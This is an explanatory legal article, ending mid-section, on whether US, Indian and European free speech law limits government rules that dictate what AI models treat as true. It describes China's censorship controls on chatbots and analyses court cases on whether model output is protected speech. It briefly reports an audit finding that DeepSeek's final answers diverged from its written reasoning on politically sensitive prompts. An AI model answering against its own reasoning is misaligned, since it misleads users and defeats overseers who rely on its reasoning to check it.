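# Constitutional limits on government rules about what AI models must treat as true

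## What a government rule on truth asks of an AI model, and the tests it must pass

A truth mandate is a government rule or demand that an AI model suppress a claim, assert it, label it false, or meet an official standard of accuracy. Governments have long punished people for some false statements, such as fraud and libel. AI models give governments a new point of control, because a few companies decide in advance how a chatbot will answer millions of users. Whether a government may use that control depends on the free speech guarantees that bind it, and American, Indian and European law limit it in different ways.

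China has the most developed truth mandate now in force. The central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) took effect on August 15, 2023, and cover anyone who offers the mainland public a service that generates text, images, audio or video. Article 4 requires these services to "uphold the Core Socialist Values" and lists forbidden content, including incitement to subvert the state, harm to the nation's image, and "fake and harmful information". The English translation omits the verb that governs this list, but a Chinese-language copy, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2024), gives it as 不得生成, "must not generate". The ban therefore applies when the model produces its output, whether or not anyone publishes it.

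Article 4 also calls for effective measures to make output more accurate and reliable. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, retrain the model and report to the authorities. Services capable of swaying public opinion must undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator. CEIAS, a European institute for Asian studies, reported that 611 generative AI services had completed this registration by November 2025. In September 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, announced that a campaign against AI misuse had removed more than 5.61 million items and that chatbots such as ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen had tightened their review of training and output content (Xinhua, *China cracks down on AI misuse*, 2026). The campaign also covered impersonation, vulgarity and harm to minors, so the total doesn't show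 how many false claims were removed.

As written, the clause applies only to what is both false and harmful, and that limit would matter a lot to a court reviewing the rule. China's constitution guarantees freedom of speech, but no Chinese court can strike down a regulation for violating that guarantee.

### Where a developer shapes what a model says

Developers influence a model's answers at four points, and a state order can reach any of them.

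The earliest point of intervention is the choice of training text. A language model learns by predicting the next word across a very large body of text, so the facts, phrases and opinions common in that text become common in its answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes developers filtering the text before training to cut harmful content and duplicates. A state order changes what text remains for the model to learn from. Under the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a Chinese national standard that supports the registration system, providers are to sample each source and reject it if more than 5 percent of its content is "illegal and unhealthy", a category that includes violations of socialist core values. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, a paper on how censors could use the methods that developers use to steer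 models, point out that a model cannot produce information missing from its training text unless someone supplies it later. Training text is also the most expensive point to change, because the developer has to train the model again from scratch.

State influence can enter a model through its training data without any government order. Fortune (2026) described research in *Nature* in which several Claude and GPT models reproduced distinctive phrases from Chinese state-coordinated media at rates from 3 to nearly 10 percent. No Chinese law required their American developers to train on that material.

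A newly trained model can continue a passage of text but is poor at answering questions, so its developer teaches it how to answer in a stage called post-training. In the common method, people choose the better of two answers, a second program is trained to predict their choices, and the developer adjusts the model until its answers score well with that program. Some developers replace much of the human comparison with a written set of principles. Whoever instructs the people comparing answers or writes the principles decides which answers are preferred. A government could take that role or supply the test that the model must pass. Ball and Hackemann relay reports that the Chinese regulator has companies prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must decline, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

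The published standard sets lower minimums for its reference tests of 2,000 general questions and 500 questions that the model should refuse. It also requires that at least 90 percent of sampled answers be free of 31 listed risks. The tests include another 500 questions that the model should *not* refuse, on subjects such as China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs", so a company cannot pass by making its model refuse to discuss politics.

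The system prompt is a set of instructions that the developer gives the model before each conversation, usually hidden from the user. A change to it takes almost no effort, works immediately and leaves the underlying model unaltered. An official could have a line added in an afternoon telling the model to treat a ministry's casualty figures as correct. The side effects are harder to control. Ball and Hackemann attribute abrupt shifts in Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to edits of this kind, and note that an instruction to be more "politically incorrect" also led to antisemitic answers and praise of Hitler.

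The last stage is the output filter, a separate program that checks the model's answer and blocks or changes it before the user sees it. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, 2026) tested five Chinese chatbots with 80 sensitive queries, each in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, and recorded the traffic between the companies' servers and the user's browser. It found blocks on the user's question, on web search results and on the finished answer. Some nearly complete answers had already reached the user's computer when the service withheld them, which means the model had answered and a different program had intervened. A state order at this stage can be as simple as a list of keywords. The Chinese standard's reference method uses a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated at least weekly,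 so a service can start blocking a claim within days without retraining the model.

American officials consider much the same points. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum from the White House budget office, permits federal agencies to ask sellers of language models about training, system prompts, content filters and any change made to satisfy a foreign government. Requesting this information from companies that want a contract is very different from dictating what a filter contains.

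Researchers can partly measure how such controls affect answers. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. When asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused between 10 and 60 percent of the time and the others less than 3 percent. The Chinese models also gave completely inaccurate answers in roughly 8 to 22 percent of cases, against 6 to 10 percent for the foreign models that were scored. One Chinese model called Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, a Japanese scientist. Pan and Xu note that their comparison cannot prove that regulation caused the gap, although the gap in refusals shrinks on less sensitive questions, as one would expect if it had.

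A model is accurate to the extent that its statements match the world, and honest to the extent that they match what the model itself represents as true. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of the Chinese model DeepSeek, found that the model's final answers differed from its written reasoning, most of all on politically sensitive prompts. Written reasoning is imperfect evidence of what a model represents as true, but the finding suggests that answers can be both less accurate and less honest even where a rule against false information is enforced alongside political bans.

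### Four kinds of truth mandate

Truth mandates differ in how much they leave to the developer's judgement, and that difference largely decides which constitutional objection applies.

1. Suppress a named claim. China requires chatbots to filter out the 1989 crackdown in Tiananmen Square, according to WCCB Charlotte's *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government*.
2. Assert or label a named claim. To invent a case: a health ministry orders every chatbot to add "officials have found this false" whenever an answer links vaccines to autism.
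3. Meet a general standard of accuracy or neutrality. The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order of July 2025, tells federal agencies to buy only language models developed to be "truthful" and "neutral, nonpartisan tools".
4. Obey an official body that declares claims false one by one. India's 2023 plan for a government fact check unit, aimed at online platforms, is the nearest real example.

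A single instrument can combine several of these. The Chinese measures both ban listed kinds of content and impose a general duty of accuracy. The national standard explains accuracy partly as agreement with "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception". Outsiders can check a claim against scientific knowledge, but mainstream perception is what people believe, and in a country where the state controls the press, that may be what the state has told them. Any general standard carries some of this risk, because somebody has to decide what counts as accurate before anyone can enforce it.

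Jim Secreto, a former Commerce Department official under President Biden, told WCCB Charlotte that the American order resembled Beijing's use of state power against disfavoured viewpoints. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, replied that nothing in it requires or forbids particular outputs. The text supports Chilson's reading better. The order governs only what the government buys, names no claim that a model must make or avoid, and lets sellers meet the neutrality principle by disclosing documents such as the system prompt. But despite that principle, it singles out "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as an ideology that distorts output, and a company eager for federal work will notice that the government opposes it.

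A broad standard for the whole market would be a different case. *Regulating Large Language Models* (Friedl and Nicholas, 2024) summarises a discussion among 27 scholars and digital rights advocates, who generally preferred addressing specific risks in specific sectors to imposing a sweeping duty of truthfulness. The group predicted, without analysing the cases, that official standards for identifying misinformation would face serious challenges under the First Amendment and other free speech guarantees.

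### The texts that limit the state

The First Amendment to the United States Constitution forbids any law "abridging the freedom of speech". It binds federal, state and local governments but not private companies, so a developer may slant its own model without violating it. A person or company whose speech a rule burdens can sue in federal court if they can show a concrete injury, and they need not wait for a fine if the threat of enforcement is credible. Users who want to hear something the government has discouraged can also sue, but the Supreme Court made this difficult in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) by requiring a specific link between the official act and the speech they could no longer receive.

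American courts then decide which level of scrutiny applies to the rule, and that choice often decides the case. They normally apply strict scrutiny to a law that restricts speech because of its content, and few laws survive it, because the law must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Laws that discriminate by viewpoint, treating speech worse because of the opinion it expresses, are the least likely to survive. Rules that apply regardless of content, and most restrictions on truthful advertising, face an intermediate test that requires an important interest and a reasonable fit. Courts apply a still more lenient test to rules that require sellers to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts about their goods.

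Article 19(1)(a) of India's Constitution guarantees freedom of speech and expression to "all citizens". Article 19(2) lets the state impose "reasonable restrictions" on that freedom by law, but only on eight grounds: public order, state security, India's sovereignty and integrity, good relations with other countries, decency or morality, defamation, contempt of court, and incitement to an offence. A rule that fits none of these grounds fails, however sensible its purpose. If a rule does fit one, the court considers how urgent the problem is and whether the burden is out of proportion to it. In recent years the Supreme Court has also increasingly asked whether a milder measure would have worked.

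The guarantee binds legislatures, governments and other public authorities. In 2023 a majority of the Supreme Court held that it can also apply to private parties, though how far is unsettled. Citizens may petition a state's High Court or go directly to the Supreme Court. Companies are not citizens, so an American developer could not invoke Article 19 in its own name against an Indian truth mandate, but its Indian users could.

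Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom "to receive and impart information and ideas" and binds the 46 member states of the Council of Europe. Anyone directly affected by a restriction, including a company, may apply to the European Court of Human Rights after exhausting the national courts. The Court asks whether the restriction had a basis in law, whether it pursued one of the aims listed in Article 10(2), such as public safety, health or the rights of others, and whether it was "necessary in a democratic society". To be necessary, a restriction must meet a pressing social need and be proportionate. States have some latitude in judging both, but much less when the restriction affects political speech.

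Article 11 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union protects the same freedom. The Charter binds the Union's institutions, but it binds member states only when they implement Union law, so it covers a French or German authority enforcing an EU regulation on AI but may not cover a purely national statute. Under Article 52, any limit must have a basis in law, leave the essence of the right intact, and be necessary and proportionate to an objective of general interest or to the rights of others. The same article makes the Convention's protection a minimum that the Charter may exceed. Private parties can challenge an EU measure directly before the Court of Justice in Luxembourg only under narrow conditions, so most challenges begin in a national court, which can refer the question to Luxembourg. French and German judges also apply their own constitutions.

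### The questions in order

Despite these differences, a court or a drafter can put the same questions to a truth mandate in each system.

1. Is the output protected speech, and whose? If no one's right to speak or to receive information is at stake, the other questions lose most of their force.
2. Is falsity a sufficient reason to restrict the claim, or must the government also show harm, intent or one of the grounds its constitution lists?
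3. Is the rule clear enough? Vagueness is the defect of a law so unclear that people cannot tell what it forbids or officials can apply it as they please. European courts approach the same problem through foreseeability: a person must be able to tell from the law, to a reasonable degree, what will follow from an act.
4. Does the rule restrain speech in advance? A prior restraint is a government measure that stops speech before it reaches its audience, as opposed to a penalty afterwards.
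5. Does the rule force speech? Compelled speech is speech that a government makes someone utter or carry, and a mandatory label on a chatbot's answer may qualify even when the label is true.

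## Whether a model's output is protected speech, and whose

A chatbot has no constitutional rights, and the main arguments for protecting its answers don't depend on giving it any. Any right must belong to a person or a company. It could belong to the developer, as an author or editor, or to the user, who may write with the model's help or want to read what it produces. If nobody holds such a right, a legislature could regulate a chatbot's answers much as it regulates the brakes on a car.

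Who holds the speech right in a model's output determines who can challenge a government rule about what the model must treat as true. If only the developer holds it, and the developer complies to stay on good terms with the government, no one else can challenge the rule. Users could still do so if they hold the right too. The Supreme Court has not ruled on whether AI output is protected speech, so lower courts have to reason from cases about older media.

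### The developer as editor

The developer's best precedent is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Florida and Texas had limited the power of large social media platforms to remove, demote or label users' posts, and NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, challenged both laws. The Supreme Court sent the cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. But the majority explained why Texas probably could not apply its law to a platform's main feed. A platform that ranks posts, attaches warnings and removes some of them under its own standards is making an expressive product out of other people's material, as a newspaper editor does. The state may not overrule those choices to get what it considers a better balance of views.

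Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, applies this reasoning to language models. He regards a developer's choices of training text, post-training goals and guardrails as editorial. One of his examples is Google's Gemini, which produced images of Black Nazis and Asian Vikings in early 2024. The public blamed Google, and Google changed the system. Barthold is an advocate, but he concedes in a footnote that the *Moody* majority did not strictly need its discussion of feeds to decide the case. Lower courts will give that discussion great weight, but they have a little more room to depart from it than from a holding.

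*Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) helps the developer argue that a chatbot's answer can be protected even though it depends on what the user types. The Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, reasoning that games communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot, as books do, and don't lose protection because the player influences what happens. The comparison fails on authorship, however, because nobody wrote the chatbot's answer in advance, as someone did with a game character's lines.

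*Moody* leaves the same gap. The majority did not address feeds whose algorithms respond only to users' behaviour and apply none of the platform's own standards. Justice Barrett went further in a separate opinion. If people decide to remove posts that take a certain position on a public health issue and write an algorithm to find them, she reasoned, the algorithm carries out a human choice, so the First Amendment protects it. She contrasted this with a platform that tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and lets the tool work out which posts those are. She asked whether any human being had then made an expressive choice, but did not answer.

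Some judges have since relied on her question to limit protection for algorithms. Barthold complains that they treat it as a conclusion, and cites the Ninth Circuit's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2025) as an example. In August 2026 a federal court in San Jose considered platforms' blocking of speech protected, but not their recommending of it, according to Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026). If judges applied that distinction to chatbots, a developer might have a stronger claim to protection for its model's refusals than for its answers.

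### The user as reader and writer

Some supporters of the developer's claim prefer not to depend on it because it is hard to establish. In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023) consider the reader's claim stronger. They accept that a company's training choices shape what its model produces, but worry that this argument would protect too much. Companies also influence their speech by hiring people and setting budgets, and the First Amendment presumably doesn't protect all of those decisions.

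The argument that users have a right to receive a model's output rests largely on *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). A federal law told the Post Office to hold communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee returned a card asking for it. Corliss Lamont, who wanted a copy of the *Peking Review*, sued and won. The Court relied on his rights as the addressee, not on those of the Chinese publisher. Justice Brennan wrote in a concurring opinion that it was unclear whether a foreign government's propaganda had any protection, but that the recipients' right to receive it was enough. A chatbot's user is in a similar position because she has First Amendment rights even though the chatbot may not.

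*Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) is weaker support. The Court overturned a man's conviction for possessing obscene films in his home. It described a right "to receive information and ideas", but it also relied on the privacy of the home, as Barthold admits. A state could argue that *Stanley* therefore has little bearing on a service that runs on a company's servers.

Volokh and colleagues apply the reader's right to a law that restricts AI output criticising the government or discussing abortion or climate change. Such a law would keep users from seeing arguments that might persuade them, and that harm is the same no matter who or what wrote them. They point out that Americans have a right to read Aristotle, even though courts periodically hold that the dead have no constitutional rights.

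Lawrence Lessig, a law professor at Harvard, objects that having an audience does not make everything protected speech. He relies on *Bluman v. FEC* (2011), in which a federal court upheld a ban on campaign spending by certain foreigners even though some American voters might have wanted to hear from them. Volokh and colleagues reply that *Bluman* falls under special rules about foreigners taking part in elections, and that *Lamont* still protects foreign propaganda outside that context. Their reading fits both cases better, since the Supreme Court affirmed *Bluman* without casting doubt on *Lamont*.

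Readers also need standing to sue, and *Murthy* made that difficult to establish where officials had only pressured a platform. A statute that names a forbidden claim should be easier to challenge, because its text identifies what readers will no longer receive.

Users also have a claim as writers. Someone who drafts a petition with a chatbot is using a tool of speech, and several appeals courts have protected filming police officers in public because the person filming can use the recording to say something later. Mark and Scher (2025) similarly conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that the First Amendment probably protects what people create with a language model, but not the model as a speaker in its own right. Sunstein (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, likewise looks to how a restriction affects human speakers and listeners. The writer's claim fits a petition well,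 but it is weaker when someone only asks for a casualty figure and reads it, and truth mandates will often concern questions of that kind.

### The argument that nobody is speaking

Lessig makes a wider argument, quoted by Volokh and colleagues, against protecting speech that an algorithm originates and whose substance is "not in any meaningful sense programmed by any individual in advance". Under this test, a paragraph that a language model composes for one user would be unprotected, unlike a recorded telephone menu, whose words somebody chose.

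Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025) argue in *Intentionally Unintentional* that courts have protected armbands, music and computer code because a person meant to convey something by them. If someone accidentally spills paint on a sheet of paper, the police can throw the paper away without raising a free speech question, even if a passer-by sees meaning in it. They argue that a language model has no intentions and that its developer cannot predict what it will produce. Developers also often disclaim the output. Google, for example, tells users that Gemini's suggestions don't represent its views. Atkinson and colleagues conclude that there is usually no speaker, and therefore no speech for a listener to receive.

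Other scholars reach the same conclusion for different reasons. Peter Salib, in *AI outputs are not protected speech* (2024), argues that when a model produces text, nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating anything. Austin and Levy, in *Speech Certainty* (2025), propose a test to distinguish speech from other algorithmic output. According to Lawfare, a legal publication, the test requires speakers to know what they are saying as they say it, and no one has that knowledge of a chatbot's answer.

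The claim about developers is fairly strong, at least for answers that no one at the company thought about, but the claim about listeners is weaker. *Lamont* did not depend on the sender having rights, so Atkinson and colleagues need a further rule that the source must at least be human. No Supreme Court case has adopted or rejected that rule, because until recently nearly everything people read had a human author. The rock is also a poor comparison for a truth mandate. A government that bans an answer about vaccines does so because of what readers might come to believe, while a city that clears a rock from a park is not concerned with what visitors learn from it.

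*The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026) argues that it doesn't matter that the speaker isn't human, since the Supreme Court already protects corporations' speech. Atkinson and colleagues answer that corporations, unlike models, consist of people. The distinction is fair, but it leaves open whether the people who develop a model have done enough to count as speaking.

Atkinson and colleagues fear that protecting AI output as speech would stop governments from dealing with misinformation and other harms. The digital rights group EFF fears that without this protection, a government could ban chatbots that criticise the administration. Both fears are reasonable, and a court might respond by protecting output in general while allowing narrow rules against serious harm, as American law already does for human speech.

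Lawyers for injured users often avoid the debate by calling a chatbot a product. Manufacturers are liable for defective designs, and on this view a chatbot without an age check is like a car without a seat belt. Barthold replies that books and films are products too, and that a disturbing message doesn't make them defective.

Older cases mostly decline to treat a false statement as a product defect. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became severely ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia, and the Ninth Circuit refused to treat the book's contents as a product. It distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, because it considered them technical tools like a compass. A chatbot that calculates a drug dose has something in common with the chart, while one that explains a disputed election is much closer to the encyclopedia.

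### *Garcia* and the cases since

One American court has directly faced the question of whether a model's output is protected speech, and declined to answer it. A mother sued Character Technologies, the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. He had become attached to a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character. The company asked the federal court in Florida to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the First Amendment barred the claims. On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed.

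At this point in an American lawsuit, before anyone has presented evidence, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they could support a claim. Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, but wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the model's output was speech "at this stage". The company had compared its service to video games and other protected media, but in her view it had not explained what made them alike or why "words strung together by an LLM" were speech at all. She also relied on Barrett's opinion in *Moody*.

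She ruled just as narrowly on the product claims. Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* reports that she treated the app as a product only so far as the claims arose from defects in the app, such as its failure to verify users' ages, and not from "ideas or expressions" within it. Goldman, a law professor, considers that distinction illusory, because nobody can discuss the app's defects without discussing what it does. Even so, the order does little to help a state punish a chatbot for a false statement, since the statement is an idea or expression within the app.

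Accounts of the case have often overstated Conway's ruling. She did not hold that language models are not speech, though Courthouse News reported that she had said so. Nor did she hold that the First Amendment does not apply, though the Tech Justice Law Project, which represented the mother, concluded that it does not. Goldman expected the company to raise the First Amendment issue again once there was evidence. The company had no automatic right to appeal immediately, according to *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page from the free speech organisation FIRE. The parties then settled, and the case ended without a definitive answer, as Lyons (2026) notes in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, so it binds no other court.

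The company's tactics may have contributed to the result. Goldman observes that the company emphasised its users' right to receive content rather than its own right to publish, which would let it deny being a publisher if someone later sued it for defamation. But this approach left the judge to consider a string of words with no identified speaker. A developer challenging a truth mandate would probably do better to assert both rights.

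No ruling in 2026 has settled whether a model's output is protected speech, or whose speech it is. The Columbia Journalism Review reported in July that courts had given no definitive guidance. In a suit over a shooting at Florida State University, a widow alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. OpenAI has raised the First Amendment as a defence, but she argues that it cannot shield the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. In xAI's challenge to a Minnesota ban on AI "nudification", the trial judge did not decide the free speech question, as MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026) reports. The appeals court that paused the ban in October gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026).

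### Whether post-training is an editorial choice

Barrett's comparison helps test the developer's claim. Suppose a developer instructs the people who compare a model's answers to prefer those that give the scientific consensus on vaccines, then adjusts the model until it reliably gives that consensus. When a user later asks whether vaccines cause autism, the wording of the answer is new, but people at the company chose the position. This is close to Barrett's example of people who adopt a policy and use an algorithm to carry it out.

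If a user asks whether a certain village flooded in 1952, nobody at the company has a view, and the answer comes from patterns in the training text. The model then looks more like a tool operating without human direction. Post-training therefore supports a developer's speech claim to the policies it teaches its model, but a much weaker claim to every sentence the model produces. System prompts and output filters are often better evidence of the developer's choices, because the developer writes them down and can point to the line that produced a refusal.

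Megan Iorio, a lawyer at the privacy group EPIC, took a similar middle position at a September 2026 panel recorded by the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026). She said that some of what developers do to create chatbots is expressive but much of it is not, and that the two are hard to tell apart. Barthold, by then a litigation fellow at NetChoice, argued on the same panel that even how strongly a model pushes back against a mistaken user is an expressive decision.

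His paper relies on *Hurley* (1995), in which the Supreme Court let the organisers of a St. Patrick's Day parade exclude a gay group even though they had admitted almost everyone else. The Court did not require the organisers to have a single clear message. The ruling helps a developer whose model discusses every subject. It also weakens the argument from disclaimers, since an editor can publish an opinion without endorsing it. But the organisers knew which message they were refusing to carry, while a developer often has no particular message in mind.

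A truth mandate makes it easier for a developer to argue that its model's output is its own protected speech. A government that orders developers to suppress a specific claim must assume they can decide how their models treat it, and seeks to replace their decision with its own. Atkinson and colleagues accept in a footnote that output may count as speech if the developer directs the model towards one specific result. An order to add "officials have found this false" to every answer linking vaccines to autism requires that kind of direction.

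The state can regulate a model's output without conceding that the output is speech. It can order a carmaker to fit better brakes, and the power to control a product doesn't make the product expressive. But a court would also have to consider why the state wants control. Regulators care about brakes because cars crash, while an official who forbids a claim cares about what people will think after reading it. If the developer had no policy on the subject before the order, its argument that the output reflects its editorial judgment is weak, and a challenge would have to rest mainly on the reader's right to receive the output.

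A general accuracy standard is less of a concession that a model's output is speech than an order about a specific claim. A rule that a tax chatbot must calculate the amount due correctly in 99 of 100 test cases resembles a quality standard for a calculator. The resemblance weakens if the test includes questions on which informed people disagree, because the regulator must then choose which answer it wants the model to give.

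### Companies and users in India and Europe

Who brings the claim matters more under India's Constitution. Article 19(1)(a) guarantees free speech only to citizens, and the Supreme Court held in 1963 that a company is not a citizen, even if Indians own it. The Court later eased the effect of this rule on Indian businesses in *Bennett Coleman v. Union of India* (1972), where newspaper companies challenged limits on newsprint and page counts together with their shareholders and editors. It allowed the case to proceed because the limits also burdened those individuals' speech, and it struck down the policy.

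That route is little help to a foreign developer with no Indian shareholder or editor to join the case. In September 2025 the Karnataka High Court ruled against X, Elon Musk's social media company, which had challenged a government portal for sending takedown notices. The judge held that X could not rely on Article 19 because it is a foreign company, an objection that OpenAI or Anthropic would also face.

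Indian users could invoke Article 19(1)(a) of the Constitution, which guarantees citizens freedom of speech, against a rule about what AI models must treat as true. The Supreme Court has read the article to include a right to receive information, notably in a 1995 case about cricket broadcasting, and users can also complain that a rule limits what they publish. A comedian, Kunal Kamra, led the challenge to the government's fact check unit, arguing that the plan threatened his satire. A citizen who relies on a chatbot for research or writing could bring a similar case, which could succeed even if the developer stayed out of court. A developer that cannot invoke Article 19(1)(a) may still invoke Article 14, which guarantees equality before the law to "any person" and which Indian courts use to strike down arbitrary state action.

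The dispute over who holds the right matters less in Europe. In *Autronic v. Switzerland* (1990), a Swiss electronics company wanted to use a satellite dish to show a Soviet television programme at a trade fair. The European Court of Human Rights held that Article 10 of the Convention protects companies, even when their motives are commercial, and that it covers the technical means of receiving information.

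The Court has also protected foreign platforms and their users. In *Cengiz v. Turkey* (2015), it let three academics challenge a block on YouTube because they used the site in their work. In a 2025 judgment, it found that Russia had violated Google's freedom of expression by penalising the company for leaving YouTube videos online. People had made the material in all these cases, so a state could still argue that a chatbot's answer is different. The state would struggle to support that argument from the text, which protects "information" without requiring a human author.

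Protection varies between national constitutions. Germany's Basic Law protects everyone's right to inform themselves from generally accessible sources, which gives a chatbot's reader a good starting point for a claim. Among companies, however, it extends fundamental rights only to domestic ones, though the Constitutional Court has widened this to include companies from other EU countries. An American developer without a European subsidiary would have to rely on the European Convention on Human Rights, EU law or its users' rights.

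### If the output has no protection

If an American court agreed with Atkinson and colleagues about both developers and readers, strict scrutiny would no longer apply to a mandate that reached only the model's output, and neither would the special rules against prior restraint and compelled speech. The government would need only a legitimate aim and a rational way of pursuing it. Preventing people from being misled is a legitimate aim, so most truth mandates would pass.

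Some limits would remain even if a model's output were not protected speech. The constitutional guarantee of due process forbids penalties under a law too vague to understand, whether or not the law concerns speech, although courts tolerate more vagueness in business regulation. A federal agency would also have to give reasons for its rule, because courts can set aside arbitrary agency action. Free speech questions would still arise over what the company says in its own name, including any disclosure the government requires about its product, and over any penalty on a user who publishes the model's answer.

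Challengers could also cite *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992), in which the Supreme Court held that a government may not favour one side of a debate even when it regulates an unprotected category of speech. It may punish libel, for example, but not only libel that criticises the government. The case concerned forms of expression, so a court might refuse to apply it if it considered a chatbot's answer no expression at all. That refusal would be very hard to justify if a mandate suppressed only the claims that embarrassed a ministry.

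If a model's output were not protected speech, developers would still have stronger grounds to challenge government rules in the EU than in the United States. EU law requires measures to be proportionate and reasonably clear even when they restrict only the freedom to run a business. A developer there could argue that a ban on a claim went further than necessary, while an American developer could argue only that the ban was irrational or unclear.

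## Whether falsity alone is a lawful reason to restrict a claim

The Supreme Courts of the United States and India and the European Court of Human Rights have all declined to treat falsity alone as enough reason to restrict a claim. If a developer or a user has a speech right in a model's output, the government would therefore have to show more than that the output is wrong. The courts disagree about what else it must show, and European law allows an exception for Holocaust denial that American law would not.

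### A lie about a medal

In 2007 Xavier Alvarez, a new member of a California water board, said at his first meeting that he was a retired marine who had received the Congressional Medal of Honor. Both claims were false, and he seems to have gained nothing by making them. The Stolen Valor Act made it a crime to claim a military medal falsely, with up to a year in prison if the medal was the Medal of Honor. Alvarez pleaded guilty but kept his right to challenge the law, and the Supreme Court struck it down by six votes to three in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012).

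The government had argued that false statements have no value in themselves, so the First Amendment protects them only as far as necessary to avoid discouraging true ones. Justice Kennedy rejected this in a plurality opinion for four of the nine justices. He explained that the Court's earlier remarks about worthless falsehoods all came from cases about defamation, fraud or some other legally recognised harm, and that none of those cases involved a law that "targets falsity and nothing more" (opinion text from FindLaw).

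Kennedy therefore applied strict scrutiny. The Act failed because the government had not shown that lies like Alvarez's lowered public respect for the medal, or that public correction would not work. People had ridiculed Alvarez online, the press had reported the lie, and a fellow board member had called on him to resign. Kennedy also feared that a government with this power could "compile a list of subjects about which false statements are punishable", as a truth mandate that names forbidden claims does.

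Justice Breyer, joined by Justice Kagan, supplied the other two votes and gave false statements less protection. He applied an intermediate test, considering whether the law's harm to speech was out of proportion to its benefits. He was willing to read the Act to cover only deliberate lies that the speaker wanted people to believe. Even read that way, the Act covered bar-room boasts and family conversations, where a lie does little damage, and politics, where prosecutors could choose their targets. He suggested that a narrower law might survive, for example one that required proof of specific harm. In 2013 Congress passed a narrower law that punishes only people who lie about medals to obtain money, property or some other tangible benefit.

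Lower courts disagree about which opinion binds them, though many follow Breyer's because it rests on narrower grounds. The choice matters little for most truth mandates, because all nine justices were wary of laws against false statements about subjects such as philosophy, religion, history, the social sciences and the arts. Breyer limited his test to easily verifiable facts and wrote that laws in these other areas have often called for strict scrutiny. He took the point from Justice Alito's dissent, which warned that punishing supposed falsehoods in such areas would risk suppressing true speech. A rule on what a model may say about the causes of a war would be hard to defend under any of the three opinions.

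The date of an election is closer to the kind of fact Breyer had in mind. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Court said in a footnote that it did not doubt a state's power to prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. The word "intended" makes this hard to apply to a rule about chatbots, since most of their wrong answers about polling hours are accidents.

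Public correction, which Kennedy trusted to counter lies, may also work less well for chatbots. Alvarez lied to an audience that could check his story. A chatbot's user usually asks alone, with no reporter or rival to hear the answer, so a government could fairly argue that nobody can correct it. But Kennedy also required proof that unchallenged falsehoods do the damage the government fears, and a government has other ways to reach users. He and Breyer both discussed a public register of medals as a substitute for prosecution. A health ministry can likewise publish its evidence where models that search the web will find it.

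### What makes a falsehood punishable

American law still punishes many false statements, but Breyer's opinion explains that these laws are generally limited to falsehoods that cause harm or are likely to. Fraud typically requires a false statement about something important, a victim who relied on it, and an actual loss. Perjury covers important false statements made under oath, because they threaten the integrity of court judgments. Defamation covers false statements that injure a particular person's reputation. Laws against false reports of terrorist attacks or disasters apply where serious public harm is foreseeable or very likely.

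Under most of these laws, liability also depends on the speaker's state of mind. Under *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a public official who sues for defamation must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A private person has to prove less, but *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) still requires some fault. The requirement is meant to protect honest mistakes, because people who can be held liable for any error will also keep quiet about things that are true but hard to prove.

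A rule forbidding models to say that vaccines cause autism requires neither injury nor fault. It applies even if the user didn't believe the answer and the developer didn't know the model would give it. A legislature could write a narrower law. Suppose a company sells a vitamin supplement and instructs its chatbot to tell parents that the product replaces vaccination, knowing that it does not. If parents buy it for that reason, the company's conduct is very like ordinary fraud, and the First Amendment would not protect it. Individuals who sue AI companies for defamation must likewise prove an injury and some degree of fault.

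A flat ban on a claim also prohibits useful falsehoods. Breyer mentions lies that comfort the sick or calm a crowd in danger, and false propositions that people examine to learn why they are wrong. Users ask chatbots to write a conspiracy theorist's speech for a novel, or to argue the wrong side so they can practise arguing against it. An output filter that blocks the claim wherever it appears would block those answers too.

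### Fake videos of candidates

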